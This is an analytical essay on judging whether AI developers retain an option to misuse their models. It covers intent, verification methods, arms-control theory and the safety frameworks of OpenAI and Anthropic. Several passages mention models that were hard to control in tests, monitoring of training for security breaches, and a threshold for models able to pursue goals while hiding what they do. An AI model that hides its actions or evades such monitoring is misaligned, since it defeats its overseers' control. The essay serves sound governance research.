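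Withholding a model from customers does not increase the time its developer would need to use it for harm. Anthropic made a related point when it told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If staff already use the model every day, the company already has the computing power, software and experienced people it would need. Any remaining delay would come from internal rules and from adapting the model to a specified harm.

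In some of the tests that Axios's sources described, the models were difficult or even impossible to control. A developer that can't rely on a model to follow instructions can hardly use it for a chosen purpose, so the option it retains may be less useful than the model's scores suggest. The model could still cause harm that nobody chose, but an assessor should record that risk under propensity.

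Holding a model back can also be temporary. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic hoped to eventually let its users deploy models of that class at scale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released Fable 5, its first such model for general use, less than three months after restricting Mythos Preview. An assessor's finding that customers cannot access a model may therefore be out of date within three months.

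### Commitments a company can revise

A published commitment can lengthen a path because the company has to change or break the commitment before acting. The commitment is a weaker barrier if the company can change it without anyone else's agreement.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

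OpenAI's reason is that such a release would raise the risk everywhere and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. This is a fair argument, because if anyone can download an equally dangerous model, refusals by OpenAI's models will stop fewer attackers. But the company decides for itself whether the conditions hold. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The requirement to share information would let outsiders check part of the reasoning.

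Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, when it rewrote its main safety policy. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of its stronger commitments now depend on competitors. For example, if Anthropic has a model that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make this argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their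 precautions, delaying if necessary.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry most about the loss of Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. They think this makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they also point out that a footnote in the old policy would have let Anthropic lower its standards if competitors did not meet them, so the commitment had always been conditional. Anthropic also kept its existing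 protections, and Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably than they had at first, partly because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company will not keep.

They do identify a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with high standards for future models and could lower them if its rivals' were weaker, but somebody at Anthropic would have had to invoke the escape clause, and others might have noticed and criticised that. Now the lower standards apply by default, and Anthropic will raise them if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

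Anthropic can change the policy again if its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a revision and the board approves it after consulting a separate oversight trust. The company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders might have no advance notice. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, at intervals of 27 to 43 days. Many of the changes were clarifications, and one gave the trust the power to request outside reviews, so frequent revision doesn't mean the company is steadily loosening its rules. But an assessor shouldn't rely on this kind of commitment to delay a determined company for longer than its board takes to meet and vote.

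### Does every leading developer have the option?

Any company whose model is close to the best available seems to qualify for this level, because it needs an unrestricted version for testing and may sell a less restricted one to trusted customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading companies as converging on this kind of selective access. If all of them have the option, this level does not distinguish between them.

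The usual answer, that the option comes in degrees, as with the 7-day and 95-day developers, is not very convincing for cyberattacks, because companies that already run unrestricted cyber models probably differ by only a few days, and nobody could estimate such a small difference reliably. The research on filtering also makes developer B look unusual. A real company in B's position might still have the documents it had removed, and it might need much less than 30 days to train on them.

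Time to use should be more informative about biology, where perhaps only some developers have collected hazardous data. It should also separate the leading companies from smaller ones that have no specialist team. It can also show changes within a single company. If developer A deleted its unrestricted version but kept the training data, it would need 35 days: 30 to train a new version and 5 to build tools. If it deleted the data too, it would need 95 days, the same as B.

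The assessor can also compare how easily developers could reverse their decisions. Suppose A kept the unrestricted version but required approval from a committee that takes 20 days to decide. Its time to use would rise from 7 days to 25, but if management could abolish the committee in an afternoon, the path would be about as short as before. Deleting the model and the data is much harder to undo. The assessor should therefore report how long the path is, what the developer would have to do to shorten it, and who could prevent that.

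Internal controls can make misuse harder and easier to detect, even when a company has good reasons to keep an unrestricted version. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends controls that would limit even a chief executive's ability to get around the company's rules on internal use. It also plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI check the logs for suspicious behaviour. Under such a system, misuse would require more people and leave more evidence than at a company where one engineer could start an unrestricted copy alone. However, Anthropic says it cannot promise to adopt the recommended controls unilaterally.

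The objection therefore applies to a yes-or-no finding, which would put nearly every leading developer in the same group. A finding that gives a time and a degree of reversibility for each harm can still distinguish some developers, though less well in cybersecurity than in biology.

Even this kind of finding still depends partly on intent, because "retained" implies that somebody chose to keep the option, as states that hedge do. If an evaluation team leaves an unrestricted model on an old server and forgets about it, the path is short, but nobody is deliberately keeping it open. One workable rule would be to report the copy as a hazard at first, and as a retained option only if the company learns about it and still keeps it after a reasonable time. The assessor would then have to establish what the company knew and chose.

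Whether the company chose to keep the model is a much narrower question than what it wants the model for, and it may be answerable from ordinary records. If a manager reviewed the stored copy in March and renewed its storage for a year, the company chose to keep it, even if it did so only to test the next model.

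## Developer intent and what outsiders can observe

Company records may show that a manager chose to keep an unrestricted model. They are less likely to show what the company wants the model for, and the company may have no single purpose for it, because its people have different aims.

### Whose intent?

Gupta and Reddie base part of their definition of weaponisation on the criminal-law idea of a guilty mind, which separates a terrorist group's misuse of AI from a researcher's legitimate study of poisons. This idea works for one person, but an organisation's intent could mean its stated policy, its leaders' private plans, one insider's aims or a government customer's wishes.

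A developer's published policy and the intentions of its executives, employees and customers can all differ. For example, the policy might forbid offensive hacking while the chief executive privately negotiates with a defence ministry. The ministry might say it wants to test its own networks but also hope to attack a foreign power grid. Meanwhile, an engineer might plan to steal the unrestricted model and sell it. Whether an observer found harmful intent would depend on whether they read the policy or the ministry's plans.

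An assessor should therefore specify whose intent a finding describes. The leaders' plans usually matter most because leaders can commit staff, money and computing power. The engineer's plan is a reason to improve security, but it is weak evidence of the developer's intent. The ministry's plan is harder to classify, but if the chief executive knows about the power grid and signs the contract anyway, the developer shares the ministry's intent.

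Even leaders may not know what their own staff are doing. In 1973 the director of the CIA ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Scher (2026) cites this order in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* as a precedent for leaders who want to stress compliance. The order also suggests that the director could not count on already knowing about such activities.

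Sometimes a developer has no settled intent for outsiders to discover. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that an intruder in a computer network may not have chosen between spying and destruction, and may prefer to keep both possible. A developer that keeps an option open could be equally undecided, and then even full knowledge of its leaders' thinking would not give an assessor a definite intent to report.

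Intent can also change after an assessment. The main naval powers agreed to limit their large warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. The limits held until the mid-1930s, when, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), political changes led Japan and others to abandon them. An observer could have correctly judged in 1930 that Japan meant to comply, but that judgment would have been badly wrong by 1936.

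Warships took years to build, so other navies had time to react. An AI developer can get a new owner or chief executive in a week, and it may need no longer than that to put a model's capabilities to use. Findings about intent therefore go out of date sooner than findings about capability, because a change of management doesn't make a stored model less capable.

### What each observer can see

The public sees a company's products, its published policies and whatever test results it chooses to release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that an inspector who looked only at public products would miss violations that never reach the public. An unannounced attack tool would be one example.

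A paid evaluator can test the model much more thoroughly, depending on the access the company grants. But the contract may not cover the company's other projects or stored models, and staff may not volunteer information about them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons employees might hold back from outside reviewers. They may gain when the company releases a model or its market value rises, and they may have signed confidentiality agreements. A review showing that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could also help someone sue it for negligence.

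A regulator can do better if the law lets it demand records, enter buildings and question staff, but it still has to know what to ask for. Scher describes how the American nuclear regulator deals with this problem by stationing full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant, as it has since 1978. An inspector working inside an AI company could notice a new project before anyone wrote a report about it.

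Hickey suggests that a rival state could use satellites and sensors to detect the power use, water demand and heat of a large training run. These signs show that a data centre is busy, but not why. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead in AI, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. A rival can also underestimate a developer's progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed far less infrastructure for its R1 model than American companies needed for theirs, and R1's release in January 2025 surprised senior American officials.

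Spies can fill some of the gaps in what outsiders can observe. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects that American AI companies' security will probably be too weak to stop China from tracking technical developments inside their projects. If so, a foreign intelligence service could know more about a company's work than the company's own regulator. But a spy who can read a company's code can also steal it, so the company's government has no reason to tolerate this monitoring.

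Employees have the best view of the work, but each sees only part of it. In the earlier example of a covert attack on a city's water supply, members of the unlisted team would know about the rehearsed shutdowns. Their colleagues working on the maintenance assistant might not, and perhaps only two or three executives would know who had asked for the attack.

The table gives a rough judgement of what each observer could learn.

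| Observer | Technical capability | Weaponisation-type work | Retained option | Leaders' intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Partly, from released models and published tests | Only declared projects | Only what products and policies reveal | Stated policy |
| Paid evaluator | Well, with good access | Only if the contract covers it | Partly, from the model versions it receives | Very little |
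| Regulator with strong powers | Well, if it can order tests | Well, from records and visits | Well, from inventories, contracts and approval rules | Partly, from documents and interviews |
| Rival state | Roughly, unless it steals the model | Patchily, through spies | Roughly: it can count chips but not copies of a model | Patchily, from intercepted messages |
| Employee | Well, for models they work on | Well, for their own team | Partly | Little, unless they are senior |

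The evaluator, who is often the only outsider with private access, does well in just one column.

### Working from signs to intent

Nobody in the table can observe leaders' intent directly, so they have to infer it from signs. Some invented numbers illustrate how much evidence two such signs might provide.

Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a project's leaders intend harm. The assessor then learns that the team has trained a model on attacks. This happens in 90% of harmful projects, but also in 60% of benign ones, because defenders need to understand attacks too. Later the assessor discovers that the team has concealed some of its work, which happens in 50% of harmful projects and 5% of benign ones.

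In a hypothetical set of 2,000 such projects, 100 are harmful and 1,900 are benign. Developers run attack-related training in 90 of the harmful projects and 1,140 of the benign ones, so a project with this sign has a 90 in 1,230 chance of being harmful, or about 7%. Developers also conceal their work in 45 of those 90 harmful projects and 57 of those 1,140 benign ones. A project with both signs therefore has a 45 in 102 chance of being harmful, or about 44%.

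The same calculation is quicker with odds:

(5 / 95) × (0.90 / 0.60) × (0.50 / 0.05) ≈ 0.053 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 0.79,

and odds of 0.79 to 1 are a probability of about 44%.

A sign's value depends on how many times more common it is among harmful projects than among benign ones. Nearly all harmful projects train on attacks, but most benign ones do too, so this sign multiplies the odds that a project is harmful by only 1.5. Concealment multiplies the odds by 10 because it is so rare among benign projects. But half of the harmful projects conceal nothing, so an assessor who looks for concealment and finds none shouldn't be very reassured. The probability that the project is harmful would fall from about 7% to 4%.

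Even with both signs, this project is slightly more likely to be benign than harmful, but a 44% chance of harmful intent would justify an urgent inspection.

The calculation assumes that the two signs are independent given intent, so a benign team that trains on attacks is no more likely to conceal its work than any other benign team. This is doubtful, because a team that studies attacks will find unrepaired flaws and has good reason to keep them secret. If 20% of the benign teams that train on attacks concealed their work, 228 benign teams would show both signs instead of 57, and the final probability would fall to about 16%.

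The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate, which nobody has the data to calculate. With the original rates, a suspicious rival who started at 20% would reach 79%, while a trusting observer who started at 1% would reach 13%. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the project was probably harmful.

### Innocent reasons for secrecy

Iraq is the best-known case of inspectors and governments misreading concealment. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

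Iraq had another reason for secrecy. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The inspectors needed to search palaces where Saddam lived and to question staff in the office responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting him. Any information about his security could have helped the next group of plotters.

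American analysts had reason to be suspicious. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, and outsiders learned about it only because Saddam's son-in-law happened to defect. But this history led the analysts to expect to find no direct evidence even if Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. They counted obstruction heavily against Iraq and gave the country hardly any credit when searches found nothing, so Iraq had few ways to lower their estimate.

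Iraq planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and it kept the specialists who could do so. In the terms used here, it had a retained option but no current weapons work. American officials rightly distrusted Saddam's long-term aims but misjudged what his government was doing.

Weakness can also motivate secrecy. Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want other countries to find out. An AI company might similarly hide a disappointing model from its investors.

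Commercial secrecy is probably the main difficulty with AI. A company's weights, algorithms and training data are among its most valuable property, so it will try to hide them from everyone. If 40% of benign projects concealed something, instead of 5%, then 456 benign projects in the example would show both signs, and the final probability would be about 9%, barely higher than before the assessor discovered the concealment.

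An assessor can still learn something from a company's secrecy by asking what it hid and from whom. Most companies hide their training methods from competitors. Fewer would have an innocent reason to deny a project's existence to a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality, or to delete logs after the regulator asked for them. But this reasoning holds only if the company can trust the regulator not to leak, and Iraq could not trust its inspectors in this way.

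### Two theories of arms control

Two theories from political science help explain why governments facing these problems have so often failed to agree on inspections. The first, by Vaynman and Volpe, concerns technologies with both civilian and military uses, and Hickey applies it to general-purpose AI models. It holds that inspectors need more information when these uses are harder to tell apart, and that they will see many unrelated secrets when civilians and armed forces use the technology widely.

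The worst case for inspectors is a technology that has many uses and looks the same in all of them, and Hickey puts general-purpose AI models close to this case. Warships, by contrast, are easy to tell from merchant ships. Uranium enrichment is much harder to classify as military or civilian, but it has few uses, so inspectors can examine a plant closely without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft.

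Other parts of an AI system are easier to classify than a general model's data and algorithms. Hickey rates software as intermediate in difficulty and military hardware as easy. The data used to fine-tune a model for a particular task also reveals more about the developer's aims than the vast general dataset used for initial training.

Limited capability can also be evidence of limited intent. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that worked against short- and medium-range missiles but performed poorly against longer-range ones. By deploying it, the United States could show that it was guarding against Iran and not Russia, and Vladimir Putin supported a deployment in 2009. A general-purpose system that might adapt to longer-range missiles would be less reassuring.

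The theory carries over well to general models, but less well to specialised products such as a model trained to recognise naval radars. It also concerns whether an inspector can tell civilian projects from military ones, which is slightly different from whether the inspector can tell which projects are meant for harm. A military project may be lawful and defensive, while a criminal gang's project is civilian.

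In the second theory, Coe and Vaynman argue that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side could use what it learns to attack. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe.

Their model shows what determines the minimum. Leaving out their discount for the future, a state will not cheat secretly if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

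Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheater loses if caught. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the payoff the cheater gives up to make an attempt.

With invented values of S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, a 10% chance of success requires a detection rate of about 22%, and a 20% chance requires about 63%. This is a problem for AI because a short time to use also raises the required detection rate. The developer that needed 7 days in the earlier example would have to accept much closer monitoring than the one that needed 95.

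Coe and Vaynman also explain why weapons work is harder to inspect than uranium or plutonium production. Production takes place slowly in a few large plants. A small team can do the weapons work quickly at any of many military bases and pass it off as ordinary explosives testing. A small team can likewise do weaponisation-type work on AI quickly in an office and pass it off as ordinary work.

The theory fits AI best when one state is inspecting another. Inspection may even be more dangerous for AI than for nuclear plants, because an inspector who copied the weights would leave with the capability itself, whereas a nuclear inspector can't carry off the centrifuges. The theory applies less well to a company and its own government, because a national regulator poses no military threat to the company and can compel access. The company would worry instead about leaks to competitors and legal liability.

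Negotiators can ease the trade-off by designing inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States eventually decided it couldn't accept them either. The two countries later agreed on a narrower system, which included a sensor at one missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

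### Records and computing power

Scher describes a similar idea for AI. An automated reviewer would read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would never see the rest. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the automated reviewer.

Training records mainly show which data a team used, what it built and when. They can also contain evidence of intent, especially in messages that staff wrote before they expected an investigation. But a company that writes its own records can leave things out. Scher considers records weaker evidence than resident auditors provide, though easier for a company to accept. Scher suggests comparing them with things outsiders can check, such as released products.

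Records are more useful if the company has to register its plans in advance. Scher observes that if a project is then unregistered, either the authorities misclassified it or somebody deliberately avoided registration. In the earlier example, this rule would make concealment rarer among benign projects, so concealment would regain much of its value as a sign that a project is not benign.

A data centre's electricity use can also reveal AI training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found in simulations that a simple power meter could detect nearly all large training runs if the operator didn't try to hide them. Most methods of hiding them failed, and the most effective one forced the operator to use much more computing power. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had found no published false-alarm rates for this kind of detection.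 The simulations help fill that gap, but their results still need confirmation in working data centres.

A meter can't show the purpose of training. In tests of a related method, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) found that hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI received similar scores. The method could still help if an agreement required operators to declare all their work, because any undeclared work would then violate it, whatever the purpose.

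Small projects are the biggest gap in this kind of monitoring. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have produced about half of the new techniques in two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips each. No known method could find every cluster of that size. Adapting an existing model for attacks can also be a small project, so power monitoring is much better at detecting when someone creates a new general model than when someone converts one to a harmful use.

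### Interviews and whistleblowers

Of these remedies, only interviews let an inspector ask about intent directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. An engineer's answers are likely to be most useful about activity, but an inspector can also interview several people separately and check whether they give the same account of a project's purpose. Lie detectors would add little because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA requires its staff to take them.

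Investigators may one day also be able to question the AI itself. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that a captured AI attacker might reveal more about its purpose than today's malicious software does. This would mostly help after an attack, and operators might still hide their strategy if they could quickly give the system new instructions.

Whistleblowers can reveal all three levels, and they are probably outsiders' best source on leaders' intent, because some have heard the leaders discuss it. But a whistleblower may misunderstand a project or have a grievance, so investigators should check the account against records. Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most promising ways to find covert projects.

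*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends financial rewards, legal protection, anonymous reporting, advice for people who are considering a report, and enough staff to handle the reports. The American financial regulator, for example, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A reward for reporting a harmful AI project would need another source of money if the authorities stopped the project before it led to any fines.

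The law may not protect a whistleblower who has only a suspicion. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses an American law that protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee who has seen a model trained on attacks but doesn't know what it is for might struggle to show a specific danger. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that a report would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard seems better suited to AI, though it would also protect more people who turned out to be wrong.

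Companies can themselves promise to protect employees who report concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI credit for allowing anonymous reports and promising not to retaliate, but finds that its commitments lack detail. A company's own reporting channel is also of limited use when an employee's concern is about the company's leaders.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement

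The most ambitious proposal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines nearly all of these remedies. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

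At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to more capable general models and check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers.

The agreement would reveal developers' activity, and its limits on training would roughly constrain what their models can do. It would not reveal intent, but it mostly wouldn't need to, because a company that exceeded the training limit would clearly break the rules whether it wanted to cure a disease or build a weapon.

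However, MIRI designed its thresholds to prevent superintelligence, and much weaponisation-type work would fall below them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 300 million tokens, the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks on filtered models, would take about

6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^8) = 1.8 × 10^20 operations.

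That is less than a fiftieth of the level at which monitoring of training would begin. A developer could give an existing model dangerous specialist knowledge without coming near the threshold, although inspectors might notice the work if it took place in a monitored facility.

A determined government might also cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states could spend billions of dollars on evading verification. Scher thinks secret data centres would be the hardest problem. Scher also thinks the problem would get worse as AI systems took over research, because a covert project would then need fewer people who might reveal it.

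Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe is likely to be severe here, since the United States and China would each admit inspectors to some of their most valuable facilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) requires short-notice "challenge" inspections to be approved unanimously by a council that initially consists of those two countries, so either could presumably veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't let a country refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

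## Threshold frameworks now in force

AI developers currently work under much looser rules than those MIRI proposes. Most of the rules are the companies' own policies, though a few laws now require companies to publish such policies and follow them. Nearly all the rules are based on technical capability, so a developer must add safeguards once its model can do something dangerous enough. The other two levels appear only in scattered clauses. Developer intent doesn't trigger any requirements, though purpose has some effect on exemptions and penalties under the laws.

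### OpenAI's High and Critical tiers

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an area only if it can trace a plausible route from the capability to severe harm and measure how far a model has got. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a secondary list of research topics, partly because the capability is hard to measure when nobody can study weapons development fully without classified information.

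A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical when it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A Critical model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process by itself if connected to the right equipment. That last condition comes close to weaponisation-type work, but it concerns what the model could do once connected, so the model would be in the same tier whether its developer's staff had already connected it or had never considered doing so.

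At the High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls in all three areas. It also requires safeguards against misuse before releasing a model that is High in biology or cybersecurity. Only a model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

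GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical, and so the first test of that rule. The 2025 framework describes High security in detail but does not specify the Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It announced a rewrite only on 18 August 2026, eleven days after disclosing that it could not rule out the Critical level. By then it had paused the Astra work that did not meet new security rules and let the rest continue. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and four days later OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

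This satisfied the halt rule only if the August security rules amounted to a Critical standard. Outsiders can't settle that, because OpenAI writes the standard and decides when it has met it. The company did strengthen its safeguards before resuming its largest run, which seems to be the purpose of the rule. But anyone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected a more complete stop.

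*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2, welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use. But it argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the framework doesn't define that phrase with a probability.

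### What OpenAI has changed since August

Most of OpenAI's safety framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wants the new version to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release.

OpenAI introduced some of the new controls before the new text. It began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. That is a substantial increase, and some evidence that the company takes the controls seriously.

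In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it.

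Under the November account, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI relies most on monitoring and isolating the model during research, when it is least sure how the model will behave. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software.

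The High and Critical tiers depend mostly on what a model can do, whereas these reviews also consider what it tends to do. Astra had to pass OpenAI's alignment tests before staff could use it, and OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Models are therefore now checked for propensity as well as capability, but OpenAI still doesn't assess its own aims.

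OpenAI's framework accounts for users' aims through what the company calls trust-based access. Under it, OpenAI can justify releasing a dangerous model by arguing that the people who receive it will not use it to cause severe harm. It can support this claim with identity checks, established customer relationships and close monitoring as it admits more users. These are indirect signs of intent, and a customer who satisfies all of them can later change its plans.

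OpenAI's framework does not fully cover weaponisation-type work. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model that it has already placed below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. A team could adapt such a model to one harmful task, removing much of the work still needed to cause harm, without making the model more capable in general. The framework comes closer to the third level by requiring a new review before OpenAI releases a model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it, if the change makes the existing reports out of date. Either step reduces the work outsiders would need to do to cause harm, but the framework has no matching trigger for steps that reduce the work OpenAI itself would need to do.

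The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decisions. Company leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without its advice. The board can reverse a decision.

### Anthropic's move from safety levels to arguments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined a fairly fixed sequence of AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls, and set out when and how the company would test its models. After a year, Anthropic reported several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as letting a model reason step by step, and in one area the tests were not designed to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk.

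The second version, in October 2024, dropped the margin and the prescribed tests. Instead, Anthropic would make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching that level, because dangerous capabilities don't emerge in neat groups.

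The third version, in February 2026, completed the change. Anthropic still uses the safety levels to describe its existing protections, but for future capabilities it specifies what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument must cover. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. A model reaches the first when it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The developer should then be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights.

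The second threshold covers new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic describes the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, so this threshold is unusually specific about the actor and the missing skill. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, two years later than OpenAI's baseline.

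The table has no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, but it did so without a cyber threshold like the one OpenAI used to classify Astra as Critical, so the two companies' tiers can't be compared on this risk. Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it gives the highest priority and that it handles other risks elsewhere.

### Where usage counts

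Anthropic labels its list "capability or usage threshold", and usage matters most in the third row, on misaligned AI. A model crosses this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what it is doing. A model could therefore cross the threshold without being retrained, for example if Anthropic first used it only to answer customers' questions and later let it help train its successors.

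This is the clearest case in any of the company frameworks of a developer's conduct helping to trigger a tier. The conduct is relying on a model, not preparing it for harm, so this isn't a finding on weaponisation-type work. But the row shows that a company can write a threshold about what it does with a model and apply it without considering why it uses the model that way.

The fourth threshold concerns automated research, and for now Anthropic tests it only for research on AI. A model crosses it in one of two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress could speed up dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. By dramatic, Anthropic means double the usual rate, so that one year brings two years' progress. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective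 scale grows by

3 × 3 = 9 times,

and two years' growth in one would be

9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic has revised this definition since version 3.0, which left unclear whether AI had to double the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 chose the pace of progress. Version 3.4 added that progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress would slow from ninefold a year to threefold without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, because threefold progress takes two years to reach ninefold. The threshold still isn't crossed, because progress has only kept its earlier pace. Anthropic's reason is that AI would only be offsetting a slowdown, which isn't a strong reason to expect runaway acceleration.

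### Who decides at Anthropic, and who controls the deciders

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report and the decisions based on it. If a report's main justification for going ahead is that other developers' models already create similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Outside review is required when a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out important information.

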